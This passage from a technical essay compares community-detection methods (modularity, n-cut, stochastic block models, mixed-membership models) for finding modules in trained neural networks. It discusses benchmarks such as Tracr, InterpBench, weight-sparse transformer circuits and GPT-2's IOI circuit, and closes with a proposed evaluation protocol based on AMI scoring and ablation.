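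That condition on the measure matters in practice. Normalised mutual information, a popular measure, violates it. McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019), in *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*, point out that putting every node in its own group can score better than a serious attempt to find structure. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for chance:

AMI = (I − expected I) / (maximum I − expected I)

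where I is the mutual information between the found partition and the correct one. Identical partitions score 1, and chance agreement scores 0 on average. Even the usual version of AMI slightly favours the two trivial partitions, so the original theorem is only approximately true. McCarthy and colleagues made it exact by taking the expected value over all possible partitions.

Peixoto (2021), in *No free lunch in community detection?*, replies that the theorem averages over uninteresting problems. With 100 nodes, a typical one consists of a completely random graph and an unrelated division into 72 groups. Every method does equally badly on such problems because there is nothing to find. If the correct partition helps to compress the graph, some methods will do better than others. One can also combine several models into one that describes the graph almost as briefly as the best of them. With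 eight models, the description is at most three bits longer.

I think this reply answers anyone who uses the theorem to avoid comparing methods. But it doesn't show which kind of structure trained networks have, and a test bed with the wrong kind will favour the wrong method.

Peel and colleagues' argument about labels matters more for interpretability. In the karate club network, the ordinary block model's most likely division into two groups separates leaders from followers. The two factions, which people usually treat as the correct answer, are a second, lower peak in the likelihood. The degree-corrected model comes closer to the factions. If the only available labels had been the names of the club's officers, the ordinary model might have looked better on the same graph.

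They list four reasons why a partition may fail to match known labels:

- The labels have nothing to do with the edges.
- The partition and the labels describe different aspects of the graph.
- The graph has no detectable groups.
- The method performed badly.

A method's groups may fail to match the known labels for four reasons. The labels may be unrelated to the graph's structure, the labels and the groups may reflect different aspects of that structure, the graph may have no groups, or the method may have missed them. Only the last reason counts against the method. To check for the first, Peel and colleagues use the labels as the groups of a block model and test whether they describe the graph better than chance.

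### Descriptive and inferential methods

Peixoto (2021) divides methods by their purpose. An inferential method looks for hidden groups that could have generated the graph, so it has to separate structure from randomness. A descriptive method divides the graph to satisfy some other criterion, such as running few wires between two halves of a chip. To choose between them, he suggests asking whether the conclusions would lose their value if the graph turned out to be completely random. A good cut of a random circuit would still be useful to a chip designer, but a claim that training organised the weights into modules would no longer hold. On this view, the search for modules needs an inferential method, and modularity is descriptive.

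Peixoto and Kirkley show that the line is less sharp mathematically. If a method maximises a score W, one can write down a model in which

P(graph, partition) is proportional to exp(β · W)

When β is above zero, the highest-scoring partition is also the most probable. Every descriptive score therefore has an implicit model, and so a description length. The best block model compressed 96% of 509 real networks better than degree-corrected modularity did. Modularity often gave a longer description than a model with no groups, which means it had fitted noise.

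Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017), in *Different approaches to community detection*, classify methods by the problem they are meant to solve, and warn that methods with similar mathematics can have different purposes. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) argues that modularity's known flaws call for caution but don't invalidate its use.

The most direct challenge is an experiment in *The Bayan Algorithm* (Aref, Chheda and Mostajabdaveh, 2022), which compared 29 methods on 400 artificial graphs with planted communities, at four noise levels. The paper's own method, which finds or closely approximates the maximum modularity, had the highest average AMI and beat both block-model fits significantly at every noise level.

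But all the planted communities were dense modules, the kind modularity is designed to detect. Peixoto and Kirkley found no such disadvantage for block models on dense modules, perhaps because their modules were easy to detect. A conservative block model may merge weak groups that modularity maximization would separate. A fair test therefore needs several levels of noise and several kinds of module.

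The dispute matters less for trained networks than for friendship networks, because we can shuffle the weights to get a baseline for any method. We can also use ablation to rule out meaningless groups, whichever method found them.

### Test beds with known answers

Planted modules give the most control. An experimenter can choose which units may connect, train the network under that restriction, and then add weak random weights everywhere so that the zeros don't reveal the groups. The groups still need ablation tests, because a network can solve a task differently than its designer intended. The table shows what each kind of method should find if the signal is strong.

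| Planted modules | N-cut or modularity | Co-clustering or block model | Mixed membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Found | Found | Found |
| Same role | Mostly missed | Found | Found |
| Overlapping | Shared units forced into one module | Shared units in a group of their own | Shared units assigned to both modules |

Only overlapping modules distinguish latent models from clustering in general. Planted dense modules are useful for catching bugs, and planted roles are useful for measuring how badly the n-cut performs.

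Compiled transformers are the next step up. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so a method's output can be checked against the program. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that the clarity of such weights comes from the compiler, not from training. Failure on them counts against a method, but success may not carry over to trained weights. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, is more realistic. It consists of transformers trained so that intervening on chosen components has the effects a known program prescribes, while intervening on the others has no effect.

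Weight-sparse transformers learn their own solutions. Gao and colleagues released their models together with circuits for 20 simple tasks in Python code. To find a circuit, they trained an on-off switch for every node, rewarding low error on the task and a small number of active nodes. They interpreted three of the circuits by hand, taking roughly one working day for each.

One of these circuits tracks how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than good performance on the task used to find it.

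*Individual Parameters* uses a language model to write a short description of when a given weight matters. The test removes the weight everywhere, then restores it only where the description applies, which must undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring it only where the description doesn't apply must undo at most 25%. On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. One could use these descriptions to check whether the weights between two groups matter on the same kind of text.

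In sparse models, however, many roles may have only one member, because training discourages the use of more neurons than necessary for a concept. This makes sparse models less useful for testing role groups than for testing overlap. A node that appears in several of the 20 circuits has several known functions, so a mixed-membership model should assign it to several groups.

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small is more suitable for testing roles, since its 26 heads share only seven roles. Researchers established the roles by patching, which means replacing a component's activations with those from another prompt and measuring how the model's answer changes. The circuit can be used to test both whether a method finds the 26 heads and whether it divides them by role. A method that put exactly these heads into one group would find the circuit perfectly but score 0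 on the roles.

In the nearest existing test, Li and colleagues compared these roles with communities based on activity. They measured agreement with normalised mutual information, which is only about 0.24 to 0.29 when rescaled so that shuffled roles score 0. On average, 81% to 85% of the heads were in the main community for their role, compared with 66% when the roles were shuffled. The shuffling ignored layers, so depth may explain part of the remaining agreement.

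### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal. Its thresholds are judgement calls, and anyone who uses it should fix them before fitting anything.

1. **Choose the targets.** Use planted ReLU networks for all three kinds of module, the IOI roles in GPT-2 small for role groups, and the 20 sparse circuits for overlap. State in advance whether the target is a whole circuit or a role.
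2. **Build one graph for each network.** Remove silent units, merge duplicates, normalise scales, and keep signs and directions. If a clustering method needs absolute values, run the latent model on absolute values too. Otherwise the latent model may win only because it had more information.
3. **Check the labels.** Test whether the known groups describe the graph better than labels shuffled within each layer. If they don't, this graph can't be used to compare methods.
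4. **Run strong baselines.** These should include spectral clustering with eigenvectors from both ends of the spectrum, modularity, co-clustering of adjacent layers, k-means on each unit's connections, and clustering by shared neighbours. The latent models should include a degree-corrected block model, a mixed-membership model and signed positions.
5. **Tune equally.** Give every method the same computing time and at least 20 random starts. Compare all of them at 4, 8, 16 and 32 groups, and then let each choose its own number. Set all other options on separate planted networks.
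6. **Measure stability.** Compare the partitions from different starts, and train each planted network five times. Also rescale the hidden units at random and repeat the fits, with and without normalisation.
7. **Score the agreement.** Use AMI for partitions. For overlapping groups, divide the number of units that the found group and the known group share by the number in either. Compare both scores with labels shuffled within layers.
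8. **Ablate.** Replace each group's activations with their averages and measure the damage on every task. Compare it with 1,000 random groups that have the same number of units in each layer, and test sufficiency as well as necessity.

Random starts matter for both latent models and clustering. In an example from the graph-tool guide, extra searching after a standard fit shortened the description of the neural network of the worm *C. elegans* by about 160 bits. Modularity has a related problem, since very different partitions often have nearly the same score.

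The rescaling check works exactly for ReLU units. In GPT-2, it also works for the value channels inside attention heads if the weights and bias that produce a channel are multiplied by some factor and the weights applied to its output are divided by the same factor. The check isn't reliable in Gao and colleagues' sparse models, which keep only about a quarter of activations nonzero, because rescaling could change which activations are kept.

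Ablation results need a correction for the number of comparisons. Testing 30 groups on 20 tasks gives 600 comparisons, and in about six of them the group would beat 99% of random groups by luck. One should repeat the whole analysis after shuffling units between groups within each layer, and count how many shuffled groups pass the same threshold.

A latent model that beats random groups may still not beat clustering. Suppose a latent model finds a group of 20 units, and the closest clustering group has 14 of them plus six others. The two groups differ in 12 units, so those are the ones to test. One can keep the 14 shared units active with either the latent model's other six or the clustering method's other six, and freeze every other unit in those layers at its average. If the network can still do the task only with the latent model's six, the latent model's group is the better one. This test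 works even when the units are redundant, whereas redundancy would hide the difference if one only removed six units at a time.

### What would count for and against

The latent model would clearly succeed if it found a group that shares at least half its units with a known module, when no group found by clustering shares more than a quarter of its units with that module. The group should appear from most starting points, and its extra units should pass the test just described. Success on planted overlaps would show only that the method works when its assumptions hold. The sparse circuits would give much more persuasive evidence, because nobody planted the overlaps there.

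If the latent model beats the n-cut but ties with co-clustering, the result supports looking for roles but not using latent models. A lead that disappears once clustering gets normalised weights or signs also wouldn't support using latent models. If the latent model has a better likelihood but no better ablation results, that would count against it as a way to find functional modules, though it might still summarise the weights well.

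A latent model's failure would be uninformative if the known labels describe the graph no better than shuffled ones. The modules may exist but leave no trace in those edges, and an activity graph might work better. Failure on clearly detectable planted overlaps would be more serious, because a mixed-membership model that can't beat co-clustering when its own assumptions are true is unlikely to beat it on a language model.
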